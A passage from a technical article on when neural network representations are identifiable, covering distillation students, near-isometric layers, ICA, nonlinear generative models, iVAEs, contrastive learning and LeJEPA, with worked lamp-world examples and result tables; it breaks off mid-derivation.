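So low loss in two language models is not evidence that their last layers are similar, even up to a linear map. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that such similarity does occur in practice, and suggest that other influences produce it, such as what happens early in training. They also point to work in which training networks to tolerate noise in their weights made separate runs more alike.

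### What a student network inherits

Distillation is a practical test of these results. A student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained teacher network, usually by minimising the KL divergence between their predictions. Nielsen and colleagues compared students trained this way with students trained to minimise the squared or absolute differences between their logits and the teacher's. They used an artificial task with seven labels and two coordinates, the image set CIFAR-100 with 100 classes and 50 coordinates, and SUB, a set of synthetic bird pictures with 33 classes and ten coordinates.

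Each bird picture in SUB also has one of 33 attribute values, such as a particular crest colour. The researchers trained the teacher so that a linear classifier could read these attributes from its embeddings. They then tested whether a linear classifier could still read them from the students' embeddings.

| Data | Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
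| Artificial | Student, KL divergence | 0.999 | – | 0.58 |
| Artificial | Student, squared logit differences | 0.999 | – | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | Teacher | 0.54 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Student, KL divergence | 0.48 | – | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Student, squared logit differences | 0.49 | – | 0.76 |
| SUB | Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| SUB | Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| SUB | Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
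| SUB | Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

On SUB, the student trained with the KL divergence recognised the birds slightly better than its teacher, but its attribute accuracy of 0.06 was barely above the 0.03 expected from guessing. Someone who judged the students by class accuracy would have missed that the attributes had disappeared from the linear readout.

The students that matched logits kept most of the attributes, although they were trained only on scores for bird classes. This is possible because the teacher's 33 logits are linear functions of an embedding with just ten coordinates. If the labels are diverse enough, every direction in the embedding affects some of the logits, including those of clearly wrong classes. A student that reproduces all the logits must therefore reproduce the embedding up to a linear map, along with anything linearly readable from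 it. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the loss of a linearly encoded concept is at most proportional to the squared logit distance.

On the artificial data and on SUB, the students that matched logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so the experiment does not cleanly show that equally close predictions can come from different representations. Some of the difference between the two groups' representations may instead come from how well each loss trains a network. The teacher's scores for very unlikely labels may also be mostly noise, which a student matching every logit would copy. Nielsen and colleagues did not test language models.

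### Layers before the last

The results so far concern only the last layer. For earlier layers, Nelson and colleagues assume instead that the later layers barely distort distances. They call a map locally (1 + L)-bi-Lipschitz if it stretches or shrinks the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + L. A rotation has L = 0. If L is 0.1, a small step in the earlier layer moves the output by between 0.91 and 1.1 times the step's length.

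Suppose two copies of a network compute exactly the same outputs, and call their later layers g and g′. If g′ is invertible, we can translate the first copy's inner code into the second's by applying g and then the inverse of g′. Each step distorts distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so the whole translation distorts them by at most (1 + L)². A known result in geometry guarantees that a map that almost preserves distances is close to one that preserves them exactly, which in ordinary space means a rotation or reflection with a shift. The two inner codes are therefore the same up to such a rigid map, with an error of at most

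ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where Δ is the width of the cloud of activation vectors, and c depends only on the number of coordinates.

This result allows fewer transformations than the theorem about the last layer, because it rules out shears and stretches. But it is informative only if L is extremely small. With three coordinates, c is about 18.8. If L is 0.1, the permitted error is 8.6 times the width of the whole cloud, and it falls below one width only when L is below about 0.0014. Real networks have hundreds of coordinates, which makes c even larger.

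The other assumptions are also strong. The later layers must be smooth and lose no information, whereas a classifier normally discards details that don't affect the class. The activation vectors must also fill a region without holes or dents, which is strictly impossible for a language model with finitely many possible input texts.

Nelson and colleagues apply their theorem to language models by treating the last layer as the output. But the theorem requires the two copies to have identical outputs, and equal predictions fix the last layer only up to a linear map. In the sheared lamp model, suppose we also take the last layer as the inner code. Nothing comes between code and output, so L is 0 and the theorem would imply that the two codes match up to a rigid map, but they differ by a shear. The argument works if we count the unembeddings among the later layers and use the centred logits as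 the output, since equal predictions do fix those. The unembeddings, like the other later layers, must then hardly distort distances.

Controlled experiments still support the link between distortion and agreement. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders that compressed images of handwritten digits into two-number codes, using decoders whose distortion the researchers could adjust. Each linear layer in the decoder was a rotation or close to one, and the nonlinear function between layers multiplied negative activations by a number α between 0 and 1. The decoder's distortion factor is then at most 1/α³, which is 8 for α = 0.5, 1.37 for α = 0.9 and 1 for α = 1. The researchers ran 60 experiments and excluded 11 in which an autoencoder reconstructed the digits poorly. As the measured distortion approached its minimum, the error of the best rigid map between the two autoencoders' codes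 shrank towards zero, even though the autoencoders did not reconstruct the digits perfectly.

Large networks don't have such decoders, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distortion is hard to measure in them. They argue that common techniques, such as weight decay and residual connections, help keep the stretching of small steps close to 1. That makes a low L plausible, but it doesn't show that L is as low as 0.001.

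### From a rotation to a reordering of units

Even a perfect rigid match leaves the axes undetermined, but independent component analysis (ICA) can often identify them from the distribution of activation vectors. ICA first whitens each code, which turns any remaining linear map between two codes into a rotation or reflection. It then rotates each code until the distributions of its coordinates are as far from bell-shaped as possible. This works because a weighted sum of independent quantities is usually closer to bell-shaped than the quantities themselves.

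Suppose that the lamp's position and brightness are independent and that all values between −1 and 1 are equally common. One measure of a distribution's shape is the average fourth power of a coordinate after scaling it to a variance of 1. This is 3 for a bell curve, 1.8 for position or brightness alone, and 2.4 for the units in network B, which mix the two. Rotating B's code until both coordinates reach 1.8 recovers one axis for position and one for brightness. These axes are unique only up to a signed permutation. If position and brightness both had bell-shaped distributions, the whitened cloud would be round, as in the earlier lamp example, and ICA could not identify the two axes.

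Nelson and colleagues prove that if two codes agree up to a linear map with error ε, then after whitening and ICA they agree up to a signed permutation with error at most Kε + K′ε². K and K′ are large if the cloud is very thin in some direction, or if other rotations are almost as good as the best one. The coordinates don't have to be independent, as long as ICA has a clear best rotation. Because independence isn't required, agreement between the two sets of axes is evidence only of statistical identifiability, not of structural identifiability.

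The axes that ICA finds can be more useful than arbitrary ones. Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a network trained on microscope images of cells, and used decision trees to detect whether an experimenter had disrupted a particular gene. Decision trees split on one coordinate at a time, so their performance depends on the choice of axes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the trees scored 0.705 to 0.815 with the ICA axes across the six genes tested, and 0.023 to 0.043 lower with randomly rotated axes. The researchers did not check whether retraining OpenPhenom would yield the same axes.

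### Measured errors in pretrained models

Nelson and colleagues did compare separately trained copies of other published models, including the Pythia-160M pair from the earlier sections. The table gives the average error after the best map of each kind, as a share of the largest distance between any two activation vectors. The rigid maps could also rescale all vectors by the same factor. For ICA, the researchers fitted the axes to each model separately and then matched them between models. The last column shows how much this reduces the error compared with the best permutation of the original units, as a share of the reduction the best rigid map achieves. Masked autoencoders are image networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture.

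| Models | Best permutation | Best rigid map | Best linear map | ICA | Share of the rigid map's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 1 | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 2 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 40% |

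In every pair, a rotation explains much of the mismatch between units, and ICA recovers part of that rotation. But the results don't closely match the theorems. The two Pythia models differ by less than the last-layer theorem allows. For the masked autoencoders, Nelson and colleagues expected a rigid relation, but a linear map cuts the remaining error by more than half, so these networks seem to differ by some stretching as well as a rotation.

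The size of the errors is hard to interpret. The researchers measured each error on the data used to fit the map, which favours linear maps over rigid ones. A few unusually long vectors would increase the largest distance and make every error look small. The researchers also gave no comparison with unrelated networks to show what error to expect by chance. Because the Pythia and ResNet vectors come from the last layer before the output, these figures do not test the theorem about earlier layers in language models or classifiers.

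### Shared recipes and different ones

The models in each pair had the same training data and loss, and all but one pair, two masked autoencoders of different sizes, had the same architecture. The evidence suggests that the representations in such pairs approximately match up to a rotation or linear map, at least in the layers that researchers compared. Nearly identical predictions alone don't guarantee this match, because the counterexample also applies to two copies of one architecture trained on the same data. The match probably also depends on the shared training recipe, and models from different developers may not share the parts of the recipe that produce it.

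Two language models with the same vocabulary can be compared more directly by computing the logit distance, if their complete logits are available. If this distance is small compared with the spread of the logits, the last layers must be close to linearly related, whatever the architectures and training data. A small difference in loss does not guarantee this. Models with different vocabularies, or a vision model and a language model, have no common logits to compare, so none of these theorems limits how different their representations can be.

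## Why can a generative model fit its data perfectly and still have the wrong latent variables?

The theorems about predictions compare one model with another, so they don't show whether either matches the world. Generative models seem more likely to match it, because they include an explicit guess about what produced the data. A generative model draws a few latent variables z from a simple distribution, the prior, and passes them through a function f, the generator, to produce an observation x = f(z), such as a picture. In the lamp world, the true latent variables are the position p and the brightness b, and the true generator is everything between the lamp and the camera's output.

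Training adjusts the generator, and sometimes the prior, until the model's pictures have the same distribution as the real ones. Representing a picture means finding the z that would produce it. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), a common type of generative model, a second network learns to approximate this step. But training compares only the distributions of pictures, and different latent variables can produce the same distribution if the generator changes to match.

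### A rotation that grows with distance

Suppose again that the lamps form a round cloud, with p and b independent and each following a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A linear readout can undo a fixed rotation of this cloud. Instead, we can rotate each point around the origin by an angle, in radians, equal to its distance r from the origin:

u = p cos r − b sin r, v = p sin r + b cos r, with r = √(p² + b²).

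Every point stays on its own circle. The density of the cloud depends only on r, so it is constant along each circle, and turning the circles by different angles leaves the density unchanged. So the new variables u and v are also independent standard Gaussians. A model whose generator first undoes the rotation and then applies the true generator produces the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no amount of data can distinguish it from the true model.

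The new code is still badly scrambled. Lamps of average brightness (b = 0) at positions 1, 2 and 3 have the codes (0.54, 0.84), (−0.83, 1.82) and (−2.97, 0.42). As such a lamp moves steadily to the right, its code traces a spiral.

We can measure how well a linear probe recovers the position by R², the share of the variance in p that the probe explains. Because u and v are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the best linear probe has R² = E[pu]² + E[pv]², where E is the average over lamps. Averaging around each circle first gives E[pu] = ½E[r² cos r], or about −0.22, and E[pv] = ½E[r² sin r], or about 0.76. R² is therefore about 0.63 for position, and the same for brightness. Doubling the angle of rotation lowers R² to about 0.16, and faster spirals bring it as close to zero as we like. A flexible nonlinear probe trained on enough labelled lamps could still recover the position, because the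 rotation loses no information.

The trick also works when the latent variables aren't Gaussian. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) describes a version for latent variables spread evenly over a square. This version rotates the points inside a disc by an angle that shrinks to zero at the disc's edge, and leaves all other points alone. So even someone who knew the correct code everywhere outside the disc could not infer the code inside it.

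### Independent variables that are not the true ones

ICA, a method for finding independent latent variables, has the same problem. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions if the generator can be any function. They published a fuller account in 1999.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews a 1952 construction by Georges Darmois that shows how easily independent variables can be found. Suppose a camera has two pixels, both affected by the lamp's position and brightness. The first latent variable is the first pixel's value. The second is the share of scenes, among those with the same first-pixel value, in which the second pixel is no brighter than in the present scene. This share is spread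 evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the first pixel's value, so it is independent of the first pixel. Together, the two variables determine both pixels, so a generator can rebuild the picture from them.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that this has the absurd consequence that any observed variable counts as an independent component. By transforming the pixels first, we could also make almost any function of the picture a "latent variable". In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) add that the construction works even if the true latent variables depend on each other. They conclude that when observations are drawn independently from one distribution, no choice of prior is enough to identify the latent variables.

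Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a similar result about disentanglement, the aim of giving each factor of variation its own coordinate. For any prior with two or more independent, continuous latent variables, they construct infinitely many maps that preserve the prior but make every new variable depend on every old one. Their construction has four steps:

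1. Replace each latent variable by its percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the resulting round cloud so that all the variables mix.
4. Reverse the first two steps to restore the original distributions.

For two variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, a 45-degree rotation in step 3 turns (0.9, 0.5) into (0.82, 0.82). A change in either original variable changes both new coordinates.

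Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 VAEs on seven sets of simple images whose true factors were known. They compared six training methods meant to encourage disentanglement, each at six strengths with 50 random seeds per strength. On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59 percent. The rest came from the random seed. Measures that need no labels, such as how well a model reconstructed its images, did not reliably identify the better runs.

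We would expect these results if the data left the latent variables undetermined, but the variation could also have arisen because training stopped at imperfect solutions. Locatello and colleagues argue that disentanglement needs assumptions about the model, which select particular solutions, and assumptions about the data, which make those solutions the right ones. They don't claim that it is impossible in practice. VAE training may itself help select particular solutions. Buchholz and colleagues cite several studies in which it favoured generators whose latent variables change the output in perpendicular directions.

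### What remains is an intersection

Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe all of this freedom with one theorem. Suppose two models fit the same data perfectly, with generators f₁ and f₂ and latent distributions P₁ and P₂. To translate the first model's latent variables into the second's, we generate an observation with f₁ and then find the latent variables from which f₂ would produce it. The translation is

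A = f₂⁻¹ ∘ f₁,

where ∘ means that we apply the function on the right first. A must satisfy two conditions. It must be possible to build it from two generators in the permitted class, and it must turn one permitted latent distribution into another.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that the residual freedom consists of exactly the maps that both the generators and the latent distributions allow. One direction of the proof is short. If A equals f₂⁻¹ ∘ f₁ and turns P₁ into P₂, then applying f₂ to P₂ is the same as applying f₂ ∘ A, which is f₁, to P₁, so the two models produce the same observations.

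| Model | Maps the generators allow | Maps the latent distributions allow | Residual freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | Invertible linear maps | All maps that preserve the standard Gaussian | Orthogonal maps |
| Linear ICA | Invertible linear maps | All maps between sets of independent non-Gaussian variables | Reordering and rescaling, including changes of sign |
| VAE with an unrestricted invertible generator and a fixed Gaussian prior | All invertible maps | All maps that preserve the standard Gaussian | All maps that preserve the standard Gaussian |

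Nothing in the VAE excludes the spiral map, but factor analysis excludes it by assuming a linear generator as well as standard Gaussian latent variables. The spiral map preserves the Gaussian distribution, but no two linear generators can be related by it, so only rotations and reflections remain possible.

Linear ICA also excludes rotations, for a reason that we can check in two dimensions. Let q₁ and q₂ be the logarithms of the densities of two independent variables with equal variance. If we rotate the variables by an angle φ, the new pair is independent only if the logarithm of its joint density is a sum of one function of each variable. The mixed second derivative of such a sum is zero, which requires

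sin φ cos φ (q₁″ − q₂″) = 0 at every point.

The two second derivatives depend on different variables, so they can be equal everywhere only if both are the same constant, and only Gaussians have constant second derivatives. If at least one variable is not Gaussian, φ must be a multiple of 90 degrees, which only reorders the axes or changes their signs. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove the general case in the same way. Linear ICA does not determine scale because it does not fix the latent distributions, so doubling a variable gives another permitted distribution. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, adds that the result still holds when the observations have Gaussian noise, if no independent Gaussian part can be split off from any latent variable.

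Xi and Bloem-Reddy's theorem assumes unlimited data and generators that never produce the same output from two different settings of the latent variables. It allows noise only if the noise does not hide differences between the underlying distributions. This excludes most models of discrete data, such as text, with continuous latent variables. Xi and Bloem-Reddy think identifiability in their sense is highly unlikely for such models.

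### Several environments

One way to shrink the intersection is to collect data in several known environments that share a generator but have different latent distributions. A single map A must then work in all of them, so adding an environment can only rule out candidates for A.

Suppose we know that the lamps have the standard Gaussian distribution in one environment and the same distribution shifted one unit to the right in a second. A map that preserves both distributions must also preserve the ratio of their densities at every point, whose logarithm is p − ½. The map therefore cannot change p, which rules out rotations and the spiral. If the generators and their inverses are continuous, the only change still possible is replacing b with −b for every lamp. A third environment in which lamps are on average one unit brighter rules out that change too.

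In practice we rarely know the latent distributions in advance. Khemakhem and colleagues introduced the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE) in 2020, which learns them from the data. Its prior depends on an observed auxiliary variable, such as the time or a class label, and belongs to an exponential family, a set of distributions described by K statistics T(z). For Gaussians with a fixed spread, T(z) can be z itself. If the prior varies enough across K + 1 values of the auxiliary variable, the statistics of any two perfectly fitted models differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift.

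This is nearly the same freedom as in the last layer of a language model, for a similar reason. The log ratio of two environments' densities is linear in T(z), just as the log ratio of two labels' probabilities is linear in the embedding. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that the iVAE result follows from the exponential family alone, so the latent variables need not be independent.

The theorem concerns T(z), which may hold less information than z. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that in the simplest models one can recover only the squares of the latent variables. For example, if environments differ only in how widely the lamps are scattered, the theorem may identify the square of the position, which doesn't distinguish left from right.

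Dependence over time can also help identify the true variables, even without labelled environments. Darmois's construction guarantees independence only within each observation. If the true variables, such as position and brightness, are independent processes that change gradually, position now must also be independent of brightness at every other time. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that, with strong enough dependence over time and suitable non-Gaussianity, only the order of the variables and a separate monotonic rescaling of each one remain undetermined.

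### Interventions and several views

An intervention changes the process that generates one latent variable, as when someone replaces the lamp's dimmer. The theorem treats it as another environment. Interventions are especially informative because we know the other processes stayed the same, but they must target enough of the variables. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) gives a counterexample in which no intervention targets two independent Gaussian latent variables with equal variance. Rotating that pair leaves its distribution unchanged in every environment. For instance, if the lamp also has a colour and we intervene only on its position, brightness and colour can remain mixed. The paper also gives a similar counterexample for non-Gaussian variables.

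Several views of the same scene constrain the latent variables differently from several environments. One set of latent variables produces two or more observations, such as a picture and its caption, through different generators. Any map between the latent variables of two fitted models must then be compatible with the generators for every view. If one view has a linear generator, only linear maps remain possible, even if the other view's generator is an unrestricted network. Xi and Bloem-Reddy suggest combining simple clinical measurements with complex genetic data in this way.

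In the framework, adding a second view doesn't narrow the range of latent variables that fit the data if neither view restricts its generator. The framework also requires each view to preserve all the latent variables, which most captions don't do. Other results use noisy views or views that share only some of their latent variables. Contrastive and joint-embedding models also rely on related views, but they have no generator.

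### Restricted generators

A linear generator is too simple for pictures, so researchers have looked for larger classes that still exclude the false solutions. Buchholz and colleagues prove that conformal maps are one such class. A conformal map preserves angles between small steps, so close up it looks like a rotation with a change of scale. If the generator is conformal and there are more than two independent latent variables, at most one of them Gaussian, then the data determine the variables up to order, sign, a shift and one common change of scale. The theorem also assumes mild conditions on the variables' densities.

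Buchholz and colleagues prove that volume-preserving generators leave false solutions even when we know the true latent distribution. The spiral preserves area, so a volume-preserving generator combined with it still preserves volume. They compare volume-preserving maps to stirring a liquid, and conformal maps to moving a rigid solid.

Gresele and colleagues propose a class between these extremes, in which each latent variable must change the observation in a direction perpendicular to the effects of the others. They motivate this with the example of microphones recording several speakers at a party, where the speakers have not fine-tuned their positions to one another. Buchholz and colleagues prove that no gradual deformation can turn such a generator into a false solution while leaving it unchanged near the edges of the latent range. It is still an open question whether there are other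 false solutions that gradual changes cannot reach.

Nelson and colleagues assume that the process generating the data barely distorts distances. If an autoencoder's decoder also barely distorts them, and the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly, its code matches the true latent variables up to a nearly rigid map. ICA can then find the axes. On several synthetic benchmarks, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA separated the true factors about as well as the best specialised methods. This is consistent with Locatello and colleagues' theorem because it adds assumptions about both the data and the model. Outside such benchmarks, the assumption about the data is hard to check when the true latent variables are unknown.

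### What a frozen prior buys

Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a model strongly identifiable if only the identity map remains, so that every perfect fit assigns the same latent variables to the same observation. Flexible models can achieve this in two ways. One is to freeze the iVAE's latent distributions in enough environments, as in the example with three lamp environments. The other needs only one environment, but it requires a frozen prior and a triangular generator, in which the first observed variable depends only on the first latent variable, the second depends on the first two, and so on. Each observed variable must also increase with the latent variable of the same number. Such generators can fit any distribution whose density is positive everywhere.

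The triangular model shows what this uniqueness is worth. Suppose p and b are independent standard Gaussians, and two sensors measure p + b and b. We freeze the prior as two independent standard Gaussians, which is correct. If we list the sensor for p + b first, the only triangular solution is

z₁ = (p + b)/√2, z₂ = (b − p)/√2.

This is the code of network B, the lamp code rotated by 45 degrees. Every laboratory would obtain it and be wrong about the lamp. If we list the sensor for b first, the only solution is z₁ = b and z₂ = p, which is right apart from the order. The true generator is triangular only when the sensor for b comes first, but both models fit the data perfectly, so we can't tell from the data which order is correct. The triangular solution is Darmois's construction with its outputs converted to the frozen prior.

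Frozen environments can fail in the same way. Suppose we assume that only the first latent variable shifts in the second environment and only the second shifts in the third, each by one unit. In reality, the average lamp moves from (0, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) in the second environment and to (−0.71, 0.71) in the third, so position and brightness shift together. The frozen model still fits the data perfectly and again recovers B's code.

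Some false assumptions do prevent a perfect fit. Suppose the model assumes that the average shifts by one unit, but it actually shifts by two. The two clouds of lamps then overlap less than the frozen distributions do, and no invertible generator can change the overlap. Checking the fit can therefore reveal some errors in the frozen assumptions, but not those that a different generator can compensate for.

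In Nelson and colleagues' terms, freezing the prior can give perfect statistical identifiability, but structural identifiability also requires the frozen assumptions and the restrictions on the generator to be true. Xi and Bloem-Reddy acknowledge that recovering "true" latent variables presupposes that such variables exist and that the model contains the true distribution. They also recommend publishing the parameters of any prior that is learned and then frozen. Otherwise a second laboratory could freeze a different prior and get different latent variables from the same data, even though each model is strongly identifiable on its own.

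## What do contrastive and joint-embedding models recover?

Contrastive and joint-embedding models have no generator that researchers could restrict to rule out false latent variables. These models learn from pairs of related observations, such as two crops of a photograph or two nearby frames of a video. Pairs help because latent variables, such as a lamp's position and brightness, change in particular ways from one frame to the next. Under strong assumptions about these changes, the best representation matches the true latent variables up to a rotation or reflection. Two results from 2026 use further assumptions to remove most of this remaining ambiguity.

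### Contrastive learning

A contrastive model learns to recognise which observations belong together. Two related observations form a positive pair, and unrelated observations serve as negatives. The network turns each observation x into a vector f(x), usually of fixed length. For a positive pair x and x̃ and M negatives x₁ to x_M, the usual loss, called InfoNCE, is

−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) / (exp(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) + Σ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ)/τ)) ],

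where the constant τ, the temperature, sets how much differences between inner products matter. The fraction is a softmax probability, as in a classifier whose labels are the candidate partners. Suppose τ is 0.5, the positive pair has an inner product of 0.8, and there is one negative. The loss is 0.69 if the negative's inner product is also 0.8, and 0.18 if it is 0.

The last-layer theorem of Roeder and colleagues covers such models, but it relates one model only to another. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, connect the representation to the world by adding assumptions about how the pairs arise:

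- The latent vector z lies on a sphere of radius 1 in N dimensions, and all points on the sphere are equally common.
- The density of its partner z̃ is proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), so partners cluster around z equally in all directions, and more tightly if κ is large.
- Different latent vectors always produce different observations.
- The network is flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss, with unlimited data and negatives, and its output vectors have length √(τκ).

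Write h(z) for the representation of the observation that z produces. The proof has three steps.

1. With many negatives, the sum in the loss is close to M times an average over the whole sphere, because all points are equally common. Apart from a constant, the loss is then the cross-entropy between the true density of partners and a model density proportional to exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ).
2. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two densities are equal. Both exponents are κ when z̃ = z, so the normalising constants must agree, and h(z)·h(z̃) = τκ z·z̃ for every pair.
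3. A map that preserves inner products up to a common factor is an orthogonal map with a change of scale. To see this, take N perpendicular unit vectors. Their images are also perpendicular and equally long, and h(z) has the same coordinates along the images as z has along the original vectors, apart from the scale.

The orthogonal map remains because rotating the sphere changes neither the distribution of z nor any inner product. Zimmermann and colleagues remove it in a second theorem, where the latent variables evenly fill a region such as a box. Partners are less likely the farther they are from z under a non-Euclidean distance, such as the sum of absolute differences, and the loss uses the same distance. Most rotations change this distance. For example, rotating the point (1, 0) by 45 degrees about the origin increases its distance from the origin from 1 to about 1.41. Only the order,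 signs and scale of the variables remain undetermined, but a researcher must know the right distance to choose the loss.

To test the theory, Zimmermann and colleagues passed ten latent variables through a random network and trained a second network on its outputs. When all the assumptions held, a linear map from the learned representation explained 99.4 percent of the variance in the true variables, compared with 67 percent from the raw observations. It still explained at least 98 percent in all 11 settings that violated an assumption. Recovering single variables was less robust. The average correlation between matched true and learned variables was at least 0.98 under the right assumptions, but between 0.44 and 0.60 when the second network's outputs were unbounded and either the world or the loss treated all directions alike. Even linear recovery failed when the latent variables were so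 concentrated that positive pairs were no more alike than negative pairs.

### The same kernel for pictures and words

The sphere world is a special case of a general rule. For two observations, the best inner product between their representations is the logarithm of a ratio, plus a constant. The ratio is how often the two occur together divided by how often they would by chance. In the sphere world, this logarithm is κ z·z̃ plus a constant, so the representation reproduces the inner products of the latent vectors. Huh and colleagues use the rule to argue that contrastive models should converge even if one is trained on images and another on text.

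Their idealised world is a sequence of discrete events. Each modality turns every event into exactly one observation, and different events into different observations. Let P(a, b) be the probability that two nearby moments show a and b. Positive pairs come from nearby moments, and negative pairs combine independently chosen ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a pair is positive are proportional to P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b)). The learner's optimum is therefore

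f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c.

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, and the table of all inner products is the representation's kernel. InfoNCE compares candidate partners for the same a, so c could depend on a under the loss alone. But swapping a and b must leave both sides of the equation unchanged, so c is a single constant. Huh and colleagues also assume that the world is smooth enough for vectors with these inner products to exist.

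Suppose the only events are day and night, and they are equally common. Nearby moments show the same event 80 percent of the time. The logarithm is then log(0.4/0.25) = 0.47 for two equal events and log(0.1/0.25) = −0.92 for two different ones. Adding c = 0.92 gives inner products of 1.39 and 0, so day and night have perpendicular vectors of length 1.18. The probabilities are the same whether the observations are photographs or the words "day" and "night", so both learners end up with the same kernel, apart from c.

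A kernel determines vectors only up to an orthogonal map. If two tables X and Y have equal width and XXᵀ = YYᵀ, then Y = XR for some orthogonal R. In the example, the vision model might place day at (1.18, 0) and night at (0, 1.18), while the language model places them at (0.83, 0.83) and (−0.83, 0.83). Centring removes any difference in c, so the argument predicts a perfect CKA score between pictures and words. That is far stronger agreement than the partial agreement on neighbours that researchers have measured.

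The argument fails if observations lose information. Suppose a narrator uses the same caption for events A and B, which are equally common. A occurs near a third event, C, three times as often as chance predicts, and B only 0.2 times as often. The shared caption's ratio is the average of the two, 1.6, so the caption model cannot distinguish A from B by their relation to C, as the picture model can. Noise does less harm if it is independent between observations and never hides which event occurred, because the noise's probability then cancels in the ratio.

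Even a shared kernel describes how often events occur together, which can differ from how similar they are. For instance, red and green lights often appear at the same junction but look quite different. Huh and colleagues found that co-occurrence in small photographs and in text gave roughly the same arrangement of colours, which also resembled how people perceive colour differences.

### The Gaussian world of LeJEPA

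Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) learn from positive pairs without negatives. The network must represent two views of a scene by similar vectors. It could do this by representing every scene by the same vector, so training must prevent this collapse. LeJEPA (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) pushes the distribution of the vectors towards a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that LeJEPA recovers the latent variables up to an orthogonal map in one kind of world.

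In their Gaussian world, the N latent variables are independent standard Gaussians. The second view has the latent vector

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is independent standard Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. Each latent variable drifts towards zero and receives just enough noise to keep its variance at 1. An unknown process turns z and z′ into observations, and h(z) again denotes the resulting representation. Training minimises the alignment loss, the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖². If every coordinate of h has variance 1, this equals

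2N − 2 Σ E[hᵢ(z′) hᵢ(z)],

so the loss is lowest when each coordinate correlates as strongly as possible between the two views.

The Gaussian constraint alone would not rule out nonlinear codes. The spiral code of the lamp world, for example, has exactly the required distribution. The alignment loss rules it out because nonlinear features are less stable between views than linear ones.

Take one latent variable and ρ = 0.9. The linear feature z has a correlation of 0.9 between views. For the quadratic feature z² − 1, averaging over the noise gives

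E[z′² − 1 | z] = ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1),

so its correlation is only 0.81. The cubic feature z³ − 3z keeps 0.73. These are the first three Hermite polynomials after the constant one, and the polynomial of degree d keeps ρᵈ. The general rule follows from the function exp(tz − t²/2), whose expansion in powers of t has the Hermite polynomials as coefficients, apart from constant factors. Replacing z by z′ and averaging over the noise gives exp((ρt)z − (ρt)²/2), which is the same function with ρt in place of t. The coefficient of tᵈ is therefore multiplied by ρᵈ.

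The rest of the proof combines these features:

1. Any feature with mean 0 and variance 1 is a sum of Hermite polynomials and, when there are several latent variables, of their products. Let w_d be the share of the feature's variance that comes from terms of total degree d. The shares add up to 1.
2. Different terms don't correlate with each other between views, so the feature's correlation is w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ and so on.
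3. This weighted average of ρ, ρ², ρ³ and higher powers can equal ρ only if w₁ = 1. Every coordinate of the best representation is therefore a linear function of z.
4. The coordinates must also be uncorrelated with variance 1, so h(z) = Qz for an orthogonal matrix Q, and the loss is 2(1 − ρ)N.

For the spiral code, 63 percent of each coordinate's variance is linear in position and brightness. Reversing the signs of both variables reverses the sign of the code, so the code has no even-degree terms and the remaining 37 percent has degree 3 or more. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation is therefore at most 0.63 × 0.9 + 0.37 × 0.9³, or about 0.84. The loss is at least 0.65, compared with 0.4 for a rotation of the true variables.

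The proof uses only the means, variances and correlations of the outputs, so a simpler penalty that controls these would do as well as LeJEPA's. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof language Lean, taking some standard results as axioms.

### Why the latent variables must be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for a wider class of worlds. In these worlds, the latent variables are independent, both views have the same distribution, and each variable changes to z′ᵢ = mᵢ(zᵢ) + ηᵢ, where the noise ηᵢ doesn't depend on the current state. If every optimal representation with uncorrelated outputs of variance 1 is linear in the latent variables, those variables must be Gaussian.

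The proof treats the change as a continuous process with noise of constant strength K. If q is the density of a latent variable, the features φ that keep a fixed shape as they decay satisfy

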